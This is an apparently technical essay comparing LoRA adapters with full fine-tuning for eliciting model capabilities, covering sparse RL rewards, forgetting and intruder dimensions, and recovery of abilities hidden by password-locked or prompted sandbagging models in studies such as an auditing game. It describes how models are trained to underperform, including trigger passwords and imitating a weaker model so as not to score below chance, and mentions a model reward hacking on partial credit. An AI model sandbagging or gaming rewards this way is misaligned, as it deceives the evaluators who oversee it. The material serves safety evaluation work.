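If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and makes $G$ attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^G$. With 32 attempts and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, about 315 of 10,000 problems would produce a success to learn from. At 1 in a million, the expected number is 0.3. When every attempt at every problem fails, no weights change, whether the experimenter is training 13 parameters or 8 billion. Adapters and full fine-tuning then get equal scores because neither has learned anything.

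Kazakov and Javat trained adapters on two weaker base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus 8B. On the hard problems that Qwen3-8B learned to solve about 80% of the time, neither model got above 4% with any adapter. They ran full fine-tuning only on Qwen3-8B, so they didn't confirm that it would also have failed on the weaker models. If the adapters failed for lack of successful attempts, full fine-tuning would have had nothing more to learn from.

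The objection is too strong if "sometimes" means "in the attempts that were sampled". Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts, so a test of 100 attempts would probably show no success. If training raises each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. This would look like a new ability, even though the model could already do every step. Training on easier problems first can have the same effect, because the model then solves harder ones often enough to learn from them.

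Yin and colleagues' results allow a rough check on whether reinforcement learning widens the set of problems a model can solve. They gave each model 32 attempts at each of the 90 problems in three competition sets. On one set, the untrained model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, compared with 17 after full fine-tuning and 18 with LoRA. On the other two sets, both trained models solved more than the untrained one. Across all three sets, the untrained model solved 40 problems, the fully fine-tuned model 43 and the LoRA model 39. With so few problems, these totals are effectively the same. Training mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, and full fine-tuning widened that set little if at all.

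Partial credit and supervised fine-tuning can help get training started when success is rare. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, only 16.8% of tasks had a complete success in four attempts, but 82.7% earned some reward once the researchers gave partial credit. They had to score each attempt as a whole, because when an earlier version rewarded partial progress separately, the model learned to collect those rewards instead of finishing the task. They also began with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model. This makes the method more useful but its results harder to interpret, since those examples may have taught the model the skill. Training can also be hard to start with models trained to hide an ability, because they have the ability but may almost never use it in their attempts.

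### A thin signal or a strong adapter

Adapters match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning mostly because the model needs to learn so little from the signal. The same kind of adapter falls far behind full fine-tuning when trained on billions of tokens of raw code. In the 13-parameter experiment, 208 bits were enough to produce most of the gain, so even a limited signal supplied much more information than the model could have stored. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) adds a little evidence that rank isn't the constraint. With training that combined grades and a teacher model's guidance on every token, raising the rank from 8 to 128 on a 1.7-billion-parameter model increased the average reward only from 0.826 to 0.841.

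The reward signal carries so little information that an adapter is sure to have enough capacity to learn it, but training still has to find a useful change within the very restricted set an adapter allows. It did so in most of the mathematics experiments, but the logic puzzles and the collapse at high rank show that it doesn't always.

The distinction matters because the hardest tasks tend to need both imitation of expert examples and reinforcement learning. If a model must imitate examples before it can succeed even occasionally, the adapter has to learn from them first, and the argument that reinforcement learning provides only one score per attempt doesn't apply to that stage. An adapter that learns less from the examples will also begin reinforcement learning with fewer successful attempts to learn from.

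## How the two resulting models differ when their scores match

An adapter and full fine-tuning can bring a model to the same test score but produce quite different models. For example, training on programming problems may make a model worse at understanding ordinary English. Researchers call this kind of loss "forgetting", and a programming test won't reveal it.

Forgetting matters to evaluators because dangerous tasks usually combine several skills. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on virology questions and then gives it a long planning task. Besides virology, the model has to read papers, do arithmetic and keep track of its plan. If training damaged those other skills, the model may fail, and the evaluator will underestimate what it could have done.

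### Forgetting at equal scores

Biderman and colleagues (2024) measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests, which covered predicting how everyday events continue, working out what a pronoun refers to, and school science. Guessing would average about 33% across the three, and their least-trained models averaged about 65%. The table lists this average alongside the score on the trained skill.

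| Training | Score on trained skill | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, rank 256, 4 epochs | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| Programming, full fine-tuning, 4 epochs | 47.0% | 51.2% |
| Programming, full fine-tuning, 8 epochs | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| Mathematics, rank 256, 4 epochs | 62.5% | 59.9% |
| Mathematics, full fine-tuning, 2 epochs | 64.1% | 59.9% |

The adapter and full fine-tuning produced models that are equally good at programming, but the adapter preserved far more general ability. Its model scored 30 points above guessing, compared with 11 for full fine-tuning.

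In mathematics, full fine-tuning scored 1.6 points higher on the trained skill with the same general score. After training on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, it also learned much more than the rank-256 adapter and forgot no more (61.8% against 61.6%). Those pages are largely ordinary English, so training on them probably moved the model less far from its pretraining than training on code did.

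Part of the programming gap may come from the learning rate. For full fine-tuning, Biderman and colleagues chose the rate with the best programming score, 0.00005, which was five times the best rate in mathematics. Two other rates in their search reached at least 90% of that score. A lower rate might have lowered the programming score by a few points while preserving much more of the model's other abilities.

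The length of training matters too. On the broad Tülu-v2-mix dataset, full fine-tuning had the best general score after two epochs, at 66.0%, and the worst after six, at 62.1%. Not every mild restraint on training reduces forgetting. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning forgot about as much as usual when they added weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention layers during training.

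### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the difference between the two methods in the weights themselves. Like Biderman and colleagues, they used singular value decomposition to break each matrix into patterns:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

- $v_i$ is an input singular vector, the combination of input numbers that pattern $i$ responds to.
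- $u_i$ is an output singular vector, the combination of output numbers that the pattern adds.
- $\sigma_i$ is the singular value, the strength of the pattern.

The cosine similarity of two singular vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of the ten strongest patterns in each fine-tuned matrix with all those of the original matrix. They called a vector an intruder dimension if its similarity to every original vector fell below a threshold, such as 0.5.

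Matrices trained with LoRA had many intruder dimensions among their ten strongest patterns, and fully fine-tuned matrices had almost none. In RoBERTa-base, a small model that classifies text, intruders appeared consistently at ranks up to 16. In Llama-2-7B they appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but not at rank 2,048. Four variants of LoRA also produced them. Beyond the top ten patterns, Shuttleworth and colleagues found similar numbers of intruders for both methods in the models trained on programming questions.

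An adapter tends to create intruders because it has to put its whole change into a few patterns. Suppose the strongest pattern in a matrix has a strength of 10, and an adapter adds a pattern of strength 12 in a random direction. The new pattern becomes the strongest in the matrix. Full fine-tuning can spread its change over thousands of weak patterns, which tilt the original ones slightly without displacing them.

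An adapter's change is often more concentrated in a few directions than its rank suggests. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping report in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* that LoRA updates often have a stable rank well below the rank the experimenter chose. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. If a rank-16 adapter had one singular value of 10 and fifteen of 1, its stable rank would be (100 + 15)/100, or 1.15.

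Multiplying two trained matrices helps produce this concentration because it exaggerates differences in strength. When Shuttleworth and colleagues gave all the patterns in $A$ equal strength, froze $A$ and trained only $B$, the number of high-ranking intruders fell sharply.

### A test of whether intruders cause forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues also compared forgetting in models with nearly equal scores. On six classification tasks, RoBERTa-base averaged 78.8% after full fine-tuning and 78.6% with a rank-8 LoRA adapter. They measured how well each model still predicted text like its pretraining data. Full fine-tuning caused more forgetting on every task, so LoRA doesn't forget less only because it learns less. They showed this at equal scores only for RoBERTa-base, because the Llama models they analysed came from Biderman and colleagues and often had different scores.

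To find out whether intruders cause forgetting, they weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix after training:

$$W_\lambda = W' - (1-\lambda)\,\sigma u v^\top$$

Here $W'$ is the adapted matrix, $\sigma uv^\top$ is the intruder's pattern, and $\lambda$ is the share of its strength that remains. The table shows some of the results as percentage changes from the adapted model with $\lambda = 1$.

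| Model and adapter | Strength kept | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, duplicate questions, rank 8 | 70% | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics, rank 256 | 30% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics, rank 16 | 70% | −2.7% | −28.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics, rank 16 | 30% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, programming, rank 64 | 70% | +0.3% | −4.3% |

Weakening the intruder dimensions reduced forgetting in every case, often with little loss in task performance. But in the rank-16 mathematics adapter, they clearly contributed to the trained skill. Rank 16 is a common adapter size, so an evaluator can't assume that deleting intruder dimensions will preserve the score.

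As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened patterns from the original model that were about as strong as the intruders, and this made forgetting worse. So the improvement from weakening intruders doesn't come from weakening just any strong pattern. But intruders may not be special within the adapter's own change, since undoing any part of that change moves the model back towards the original. Weakening other parts of the change by a similar amount would be a more informative comparison.

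Intruders also cannot explain why full fine-tuning usually forgets more than LoRA, because full fine-tuning produces almost no high-ranking intruders. Among the adapters that Biderman and colleagues trained on raw code, the general score fell from 63.5% at rank 16 to 61.7% at rank 256, although higher ranks tend to produce fewer intruders. Intruders are therefore probably one cause of forgetting in adapted models, alongside the total amount of change.

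### When adapters forget more

With a high enough learning rate, LoRA can forget more than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa-base at several learning rates. After five epochs the models had similar test accuracy, but those trained at higher rates had more intruder dimensions and had forgotten more. The one that forgot the most had forgotten more than the fully fine-tuned model. Across these runs, the rank correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and forgetting was 0.97.

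Evaluators who follow the advice to use the highest learning rate at which training stays stable may get the best score on the trained task while doing the most damage to the model's other abilities. Measuring the model's loss on ordinary text before and after training would help reveal this damage.

When the scaling factor $\alpha$ was held at 8 instead of set to twice the rank, task accuracy barely changed, but even high-rank adapters had intruder dimensions and forgot much more.

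Full fine-tuning also preserves earlier skills better when a model is trained on one task after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. The adapted models lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned model, and those with low-rank adapters did worst. An evaluator who wants to test several skills can avoid this by training a separate adapter for each from the original model, but a task that needs two of the skills at once would then require some way of combining the adapters.

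LoRA tends to forget less than full fine-tuning, but not always. In one experiment in *Least but not Last* (2026), both methods reached about 93% accuracy, and LoRA forgot slightly more (6.6 against 5.3 on the paper's measure). In another, LoRA forgot much less (0.4 against 2.7) and was also more accurate. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) finds that plain LoRA still loses a substantial amount of its earlier performance. Penalising changes that matter to the original skills recovered roughly 4 percentage points, but strong penalties made the model learn less, or learn more slowly.

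### Accuracy outside the training domain

Forgetting tests usually cover general abilities, but *How Much is Too Much?* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) examined how training on one subject affects performance on others. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct were trained on medical questions (MedMCQA) or school mathematics (GSM8K), with adapters on the attention layers. The table shows accuracy on subjects outside the training data, before and after training.

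| Trained on | Tested on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Legal questions | 34.3% → 58.2% | 49.5% → 63.9% |
| Medical questions | GSM8K | 81.7% → 74.4% | 58.3% → 77.5% |
| Medical questions | MathQA | 31.2% → 21.0% | 26.0% → 28.4% |
| GSM8K | Legal questions | 34.3% → 34.5% | 49.5% → 57.0% |
| GSM8K | Medical questions | 45.5% → 46.5% | 11.3% → 26.6% |
| GSM8K | MathQA | 31.2% → 22.3% | 26.0% → 32.7% |

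Medical training is unlikely to have taught Qwen arithmetic, so most of its 19-point gain on GSM8K probably comes from answering in the expected form. Rathore and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The untrained model scored 11.3% on medical questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%, which also suggests that it lost points for form. Morris and colleagues reported that the untrained model scored 76% and 88% on GSM8K in two setups.

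The losses are hard to interpret for the same reason. After training on GSM8K, another mathematics dataset, Llama's score on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test with five options, fell almost to chance. The model may have lost some skill, or it may have learned to answer with a number instead of choosing an option. An evaluator who sees such a drop should read some of the answers before concluding that the model has forgotten anything.

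These results compare adapters only with the untrained models, so they don't show whether full fine-tuning would have transferred better or worse. Rathore and colleagues compared the two methods on the subjects they trained. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 81.7% to 71.1% with the best adapter and to 56.3% with full fine-tuning, so training on the task hid ability that the model already had. But they used the same learning rate for every run, which may have favored one method.

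The two methods also had similar effects on a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). After training on documents about a narrow subject, such as baking cakes, both methods left clear traces of the subject in the activations of three small models. The traces from full fine-tuning were slightly stronger.

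### Simple features and familiar features

Two models can also reach the same score by relying on different features of the input. For example, the correct option in a set of chemistry questions might usually be the longest. A model trained on these questions could learn to choose the longest option or to apply chemistry from pretraining. Either approach would work on a test with the same flaw, but only the second would work if all the options had the same length.

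According to *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning has a strong *simplicity bias*, a preference for simple features whatever the task, while LoRA has a *similarity bias*, a preference for features that were already common in the pretraining data. In the chemistry example, full fine-tuning would lean towards length, and LoRA would lean towards chemistry if that was the more common feature in pretraining. Many real features are both simple and common, and the two biases would then lead to the same choice.

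Intruder dimensions are unlike every singular vector of the original matrix, but they can still be mixtures of those vectors. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a vector that mixes all 4,096 singular vectors equally has a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, with each. An intruder could therefore strengthen a combination of features that the model already uses, which would be consistent with a preference for familiar features. Their angles to the original vectors aren't enough to determine whether intruders usually do this.

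Stronger pretraining can slow LoRA fine-tuning even though it gives the model a better start. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) shows this in a simplified problem where the right answer depends on a single direction in the input. In the paper's experiments, checkpoints from later in pretraining could be more accurate on the original task but worse on the new one after fine-tuning. A LoRA adapter's failure to learn an ability is therefore poor evidence that the ability is far from what the model learned in pretraining.

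### Testing combined skills

If adapters preserve more of a model's other skills, they might be better for testing models on tasks that combine several skills. The scores from Biderman and colleagues give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose a task requires solving one programming problem and answering one general question, and success on one doesn't affect the other. The rank-256 adapter would succeed in 49.8% × 63.1% = 31% of attempts, and full fine-tuning for eight epochs in 49.7% × 44.6% = 22%.

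The adapter's advantage disappears when full fine-tuning learns sufficiently more than the adapter does. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the same calculation gives 13.8% for the rank-256 adapter and 14.3% for full fine-tuning. If the task involved two general questions instead of one, the adapter would lead by 8.5% to 7.8%. In mathematics, full fine-tuning would lead slightly on the single-question task, by 38.4% to 37.4%.

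These percentages are inferences from separate tests. Skills within a real task aren't independent, and answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday events may be weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a long plan.

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, which often makes such models reason less well. Models trained with adapters became about as safe as fully fine-tuned ones, and their reasoning stayed close to its original level. This supports the idea that an adapter can add one property without damaging another, though refusing a request and solving a problem are separate tasks.

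Some forgetting may also be reversible. When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the intruder dimensions, the models partly recovered their ability to predict ordinary text without any further training, so at least some of that ability had survived in the weights. An evaluator could similarly reduce the strength of the whole adapter after training and test the combined task at several strengths. Evaluators who can train every weight could, for example, mix general text into the training data or use the original model for the parts of a task that don't need the trained skill.

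### What a preference for familiar features implies

The similarity bias might make an adapter's success better evidence that an ability was latent. If adapters tend to build on what the model learned in pretraining, they should succeed less often when training has to create the ability.

In an invented example, an evaluator thinks before any training that an ability is equally likely to be latent or absent. Both methods succeed 90% of the time when it is latent. When it is absent, full fine-tuning teaches it 60% of the time and an adapter 40%. Success with full fine-tuning would raise the probability that the ability was latent from 50% to 90/(90 + 60), or 60%. Success with an adapter would raise it to 90/(90 + 40), or 69%.

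The real difference could be smaller, because nobody knows these success rates and a tendency to use familiar features doesn't prevent an adapter from learning new ones. Tan and colleagues trained adapters that stored random sequences, which have no counterpart in pretraining. If no familiar method gives the right answers on the training data, an adapter may learn an unfamiliar one. Even when an adapter builds on familiar features, the model may have had only the components of the skill before fine-tuning.

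The same bias could make an adapter miss an ability that depends on rare features. Suppose a model learned an unusual chemical notation from a handful of documents, and common textbook facts are enough to answer most of the fine-tuning questions. An adapter might strengthen the textbook facts and leave the notation unused. This is also an inference from the reported bias, not a failure measured on a capability test.

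Full fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily do better in that case, since its own bias could lead the model to rely on something simpler than either textbook facts or the rare notation, such as the length of the options. For both methods, the main remedy is to change the training questions. If the evaluator includes enough questions that can only be answered using the rare notation, textbook facts and option length won't be sufficient. Testing the model on similar questions held out from training would then show whether it had learned to use the notation.

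## Recovering capabilities that a model has been made to hide

Researchers measure how close fine-tuning comes to eliciting a model's full capability by training the model to hide an ability it certainly has, then checking how much of that ability fine-tuning recovers. This model stands in for one that is sandbagging.

### How a password lock works

In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the password-locked model. They took a strong model and a much weaker one, and trained the strong model on two kinds of example:

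$$(x,\; y_{\text{weak}}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (p + x + p,\; y_{\text{strong}})$$

- $x$ is a problem.
- $p$ is the password, a fixed string placed before and after the problem.
- $y_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's answer.
- $y_{\text{strong}}$ is a good answer, usually from a copy of the strong model that has had extra training on the task.

The model learned to answer as well as it could when given the password and to imitate the weak model otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the researchers inserted a different string, such as a chess opening or a line of advertising, so that the model would respond only to the real password.

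For programming, the researchers trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to imitate Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion. Because Pythia-1B often doesn't attempt such problems, they first trained it to copy the strong model's answers as well as it could. The locked model therefore makes a real but poor attempt, much like a model that an evaluator can get to attempt a task but not to perform at its best.

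The model's score with the password is a known ceiling, so researchers can compare recovered performance with that ceiling as well as with full fine-tuning's score.

### Opening the lock with a few examples

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU). They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers, without the password. On the three tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than 4. MMLU required a few hundred examples.

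The difference probably comes from how much information each example contains. The answer to a four-option question carries at most 2 bits, so four MMLU examples supply at most 8. A worked solution has hundreds of tokens and shows what a serious attempt looks like at every step. It is also harder to memorise, which matters because the researchers trained on a single example at least 256 times.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on examples from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below the password ceiling, however many examples they saw. On the bug explanations, even good reference answers left a large gap, which closed when the researchers instead used answers from the strong model. That model had learned through reinforcement learning to write better explanations than the references.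 Someone evaluating a real sandbagging model does not have answers like these to train it on.

Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password, although the results varied more on MMLU. On two of the four tasks, scores also rose slightly after training on the weak model's answers, which were roughly what the locked model was already producing. Those answers couldn't have shown it anything better, so further training must sometimes weaken a lock just by changing the model's weights.

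Greenblatt and colleagues trained every weight in all of these experiments. They found that full fine-tuning can recover a hidden capability with very few examples, but an adapter might need more examples or might recover less of the capability.

### When the locked model almost never succeeds

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden capabilities without good example answers, using two simple forms of reinforcement learning. In expert iteration, the model attempts 640 problems and is then trained on its best 64 attempts, and this cycle repeats 50 times. In the other method, the model writes two answers to each problem and is trained to favour the better one.

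When models started at the level of Pythia-1B, both methods recovered most of their hidden ability to program and explain bugs. The methods did worse on mathematics, where Pythia-1B is so poor that a model imitating it rarely finds a correct solution. As expected, they couldn't recover the abilities of models that had learned to write random tokens when the password was missing. A first round of supervised fine-tuning on a few answers of middling quality helped a great deal, because the models then had some successes that further training could build on.

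The researchers were free to change every weight in these failed runs too, so a lack of trainable parameters can't explain the failures.

### An audit with five models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether a team could find hidden abilities without knowing which models had them. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

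Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that had learned to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cedar underperformed on most of the tests unless the prompt began with a meaningless string of reserved tokens. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and was unlocked by indenting the descriptions of its tools by two spaces instead of the usual four. The other three models were benign, but the red team gave two of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

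| Model | What it was | Blue team's verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | Benign | Sandbagging (correct) |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | Sandbagging (correct) | Benign |
| Maple | Benign | Sandbagging | Benign (correct) |
| Baobab | Benign | Sandbagging | Sandbagging |
| Yew | Benign | Sandbagging | Sandbagging |

The blue team got one model right after 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models, and got two right.

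The blue team's main training method used one correct example per test, a transcript of a stronger model solving a problem that the tested model found hard. They trained the model on it many times and kept the version that improved most. This raised Cedar above its password score on every test where it was sandbagging. The method would have exposed Oak too, but the blue team ran out of time before training any model on the hacking exercises. When the researchers trained Oak on them after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

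The password raised Oak's score on those exercises by only 13 points, so fine-tuning recovered about 270% of the gap between the locked score and the password score. A password restores only the behaviour that the model learned to associate with it, whereas a good example can also improve behaviour that nobody had elicited before, such as how the model uses its tools. The password score is therefore also a lower bound on ability, and an evaluator who reaches it has removed the lock but may still underestimate what the model can do.

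Training on a different test recovered hidden capabilities in Cedar but not in Oak. Training Cedar on a single transcript of a science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking exercises and by 41 points at tic-tac-toe. Training Oak on a reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score. Oak was not hiding its ability on the reasoning test, so this training did not discourage the behaviour that hid its hacking ability. An evaluator who suspects that a model hides one particular skill needs at least one example of that skill to train on.

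The blue team did badly even though a single example reliably removed the sandbagging, because it had to tell sandbagging models from benign ones, and benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and a trusted reference model gained 10 on a reasoning test. Keeping the best version from each run makes the distinction harder, because it inflates scores. If a score has a standard error of 4 points, the highest of ten independent measurements will on average be about 6 points too high, even for a model that hasn't changed.

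These false alarms matter less to someone who only wants to know what a model can do. A genuine improvement gives a better estimate of ability whether the model had been sandbagging or had never received a good example. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the same kind of task as the test to remove possible sandbagging, and they treat detection as a separate, harder problem. They didn't compare fine-tuning methods in their game, so their results can't show whether adapters and full fine-tuning need the same number of examples.

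### Adapters and full fine-tuning on models told to underperform

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) directly compares parameter-efficient and full fine-tuning. In the main experiment, a prompt gave each model an incentive to answer wrongly, with no prior change to its weights. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on four correctly answered MMLU questions to see whether it would answer correctly despite the prompt. They tested the models on MMLU, WMDP (questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity) and ARC (school science).

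The table gives the average and standard deviation of accuracy over five training runs. The last column shows how much of full fine-tuning's gain the adapter achieved.

| Model | Test | Before | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | LoRA's share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | MMLU | 24.3% | 64.9% ± 5.2 | 68.1% ± 9.4 | 93% |
| | WMDP | 24.8% | 54.1% ± 4.2 | 58.6% ± 7.5 | 87% |
| | ARC | 16.5% | 85.9% ± 2.8 | 86.1% ± 9.9 | 100% |
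| Qwen3-32B | MMLU | 27.3% | 57.1% ± 10.9 | 63.6% ± 19.3 | 82% |
| | WMDP | 30.3% | 48.3% ± 8.4 | 54.8% ± 14.5 | 73% |
| | ARC | 17.8% | 74.4% ± 18.5 | 77.0% ± 32.4 | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MMLU | 47.3% | 60.1% ± 6.4 | 62.4% ± 7.4 | 85% |
| | WMDP | 48.8% | 54.1% ± 3.1 | 57.3% ± 2.4 | 63% |
| | ARC | 47.5% | 78.9% ± 8.3 | 75.7% ± 11.3 | 112% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 16.5% | 74.5% ± 11.6 | – | – |
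| | WMDP | 14.5% | 57.9% ± 13.2 | – | – |
| | ARC | 6.5% | 80.4% ± 24.6 | – | – |

Full fine-tuning did better in eight of the nine comparisons, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and averaged 2.9 points more than the adapter over all nine. But the runs varied so much that every difference is less than twice its standard error. The comparisons also aren't independent. All the training examples came from MMLU, so the three scores for each model probably come from the same five training runs. The results suggest a small advantage for full fine-tuning, but would be unsurprising if there were none.

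Niyigaba and colleagues tuned each method's settings on a separate set of 400 MMLU questions but don't report the adapters' rank or the learning rates. A poorly chosen learning rate could produce a deficit of this size, as it did in some supervised comparisons. The largest model has no full fine-tuning result, so the study can't show whether the difference grows with model size.

The large standard deviations may explain most of the gaps. On ARC, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B averaged 77.0% with a standard deviation of 32.4 points. Four runs at 91.5% and one at 19%, about what the model scored before training, would produce those figures. The study doesn't list the individual runs, but some must have gone very badly. If a run tends either to overcome the instruction or to fail almost completely, the average mostly reflects how often runs fail. An evaluator can train several times, keep the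 best run, and retest it on fresh questions to check that its score wasn't luck. Adapters varied less than full fine-tuning in eight of the nine comparisons, which is useful if there is time for only one or two runs.

Qwen3-32B gained more from extra examples than from extra trainable weights. With full fine-tuning, going from four examples to sixteen raised its MMLU score from 63.6% to 73.8% and cut the standard deviation from 19.3 points to 2.0. The gain was 10 points, compared with 6.5 for switching from an adapter to full fine-tuning. On Mistral-24B, extra examples barely changed the average MMLU score but again made the runs more consistent. The researchers didn't repeat this test with adapters, so the gap between the methods at sixteen examples is unknown.

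A model's scores before any fine-tuning can suggest that it is hiding a capability. Llama-3.3-70B scored 6.5% on ARC, where guessing would give about 25%. If it gave valid answers, it could score that low only by recognising many of the correct options and avoiding them. A more careful sandbagger could avoid scoring below chance, as Cedar did by imitating a real weaker model.

### Adapters and full fine-tuning on models trained to underperform

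Niyigaba and colleagues also tested four versions of a Mistral model that Hofstätter and colleagues had trained to hide capabilities. Two had only a password lock. The other two had also gone through circuit breaking, which is meant to make the lock harder to bypass by training the model's internal activations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing.

The table compares fine-tuning with two prompting methods that don't use the password. One puts five correctly answered questions in the prompt. The other, called prefill, starts the model's reply with words that commit it to giving the correct answer.

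| Model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Five examples in the prompt | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 39.2% ± 11.9 | 28.2% ± 17.1 | 57.8% | 57.0% |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 21.5% ± 11.0 | 17.8% ± 4.2 | 51.4% | 50.3% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 55.2% ± 5.2 | 58.4% ± 2.3 | 26.8% | 60.8% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 34.0% ± 10.6 | 29.4% ± 10.7 | 28.1% | 25.4% |

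Here the adapter did better than full fine-tuning on three of the four models. The differences are again small compared with the variation between runs. The study doesn't give the scores with the password, so the recovered share can't be calculated.

Both methods did badly on the password-locked models. The instruction-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so its lock evidently still worked after training. With five examples in the prompt, the same model scored 51.4%, which shows that it could already answer many of the questions.

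This looks very different from the single-example successes of Greenblatt and colleagues, but it agrees with their result on MMLU, where unlocking the model took a few hundred examples. The number of examples isn't stated for the Mistral models. If there were again four, they carried at most 8 bits of information about which answers were right. That was enough to make a model ignore an instruction in its prompt, but apparently not enough to undo behavior trained into its weights.

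A lack of trainable parameters is an unlikely explanation, since full fine-tuning failed too. There is also a simple reason to expect an adapter to be large enough in some cases. Suppose somebody installed the lock with an adapter, so that the locked matrix is

$$W_{\text{locked}} = W + BA$$

A second adapter on the same matrix, equal to $-BA$, would cancel the adapter that installed the lock and restore $W$ exactly. It would need no higher rank than the first. Taylor and colleagues used a rank-64 adapter to lock Tarun, a practice model with 70 billion parameters.

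A lock installed by full fine-tuning usually changes the weights in far more directions than an adapter can cancel, but the adapter only has to stop the lock from working. It could do this by making the model respond to every prompt as if it contained the password, which may require only a simple change. Both methods probably failed because that change is hard to find from a handful of one-letter answers.

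Whether prompting can recover a hidden capability depends on how it was hidden. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked their MMLU model, they put a correctly answered question in every prompt, so the model learned to underperform despite seeing one. Circuit breaking seems to have had a similar effect on the Mistral models, since both fine-tuning methods beat the five-example prompt on them. Prompting was just as unpredictable on models that had only been instructed to underperform. Five examples raised Qwen3-32B to 73.0% on MMLU, higher than either kind of fine-tuning with four examples, but lowered Mistral-24B from 24.3% to 15.6%. Prompting takes little compute, so an evaluator can try several prompts before and after training and report the highest score.

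### Training the right part of the model

Niyigaba and colleagues' main proposal is a parameter-efficient method that trains much less of the model than LoRA usually does. An attention layer contains many heads, each of which gathers its own information from earlier in the text. The researchers grouped together heads whose outputs rise and fall together when a model answers honestly. They then looked for the heads that lost the most connections to their own group when the model was sandbagging.

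Switching off a small share of these heads was enough to recover part of the hidden ability. To recover more, they trained a small correction to each one. If $z$ is the list of numbers that a head puts out, the corrected output is

$$z' = g\,z + u\,(v^\top z)$$

- $g$ is a trained number that sets how much of the original output remains.
- $v$ is a trained list that picks out one pattern in the output.
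- $u$ is a trained list that the correction adds whenever that pattern appears.

Both $g$ and $u$ start at zero, so training begins with the head switched off and can restore parts of it. A head with 128 outputs needs 257 trained parameters. A thousand such heads would need about 257,000, less than a tenth as many as a rank-1 LoRA adapter on Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers ran the same procedure on randomly chosen heads, which separates the effect of where they intervened from that of how much they trained. All the trained methods in the table used four examples.

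| Method (MMLU, model told to underperform) | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.3% | 27.3% |
| Random heads switched off | 22.4% | 27.1% |
| Selected heads switched off | 53.0% | 64.8% |
| Random heads trained | 55.1% | 49.7% |
| Selected heads trained | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| LoRA | 64.9% | 57.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 68.1% | 63.6% |

Choosing the right heads added 16 points on Mistral-24B and 21 on Qwen3-32B, with the same number of trained parameters. Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning, which trains far more parameters, added 3 and 6.5 points. On Qwen3-32B, switching off the selected heads, with no training, scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning.

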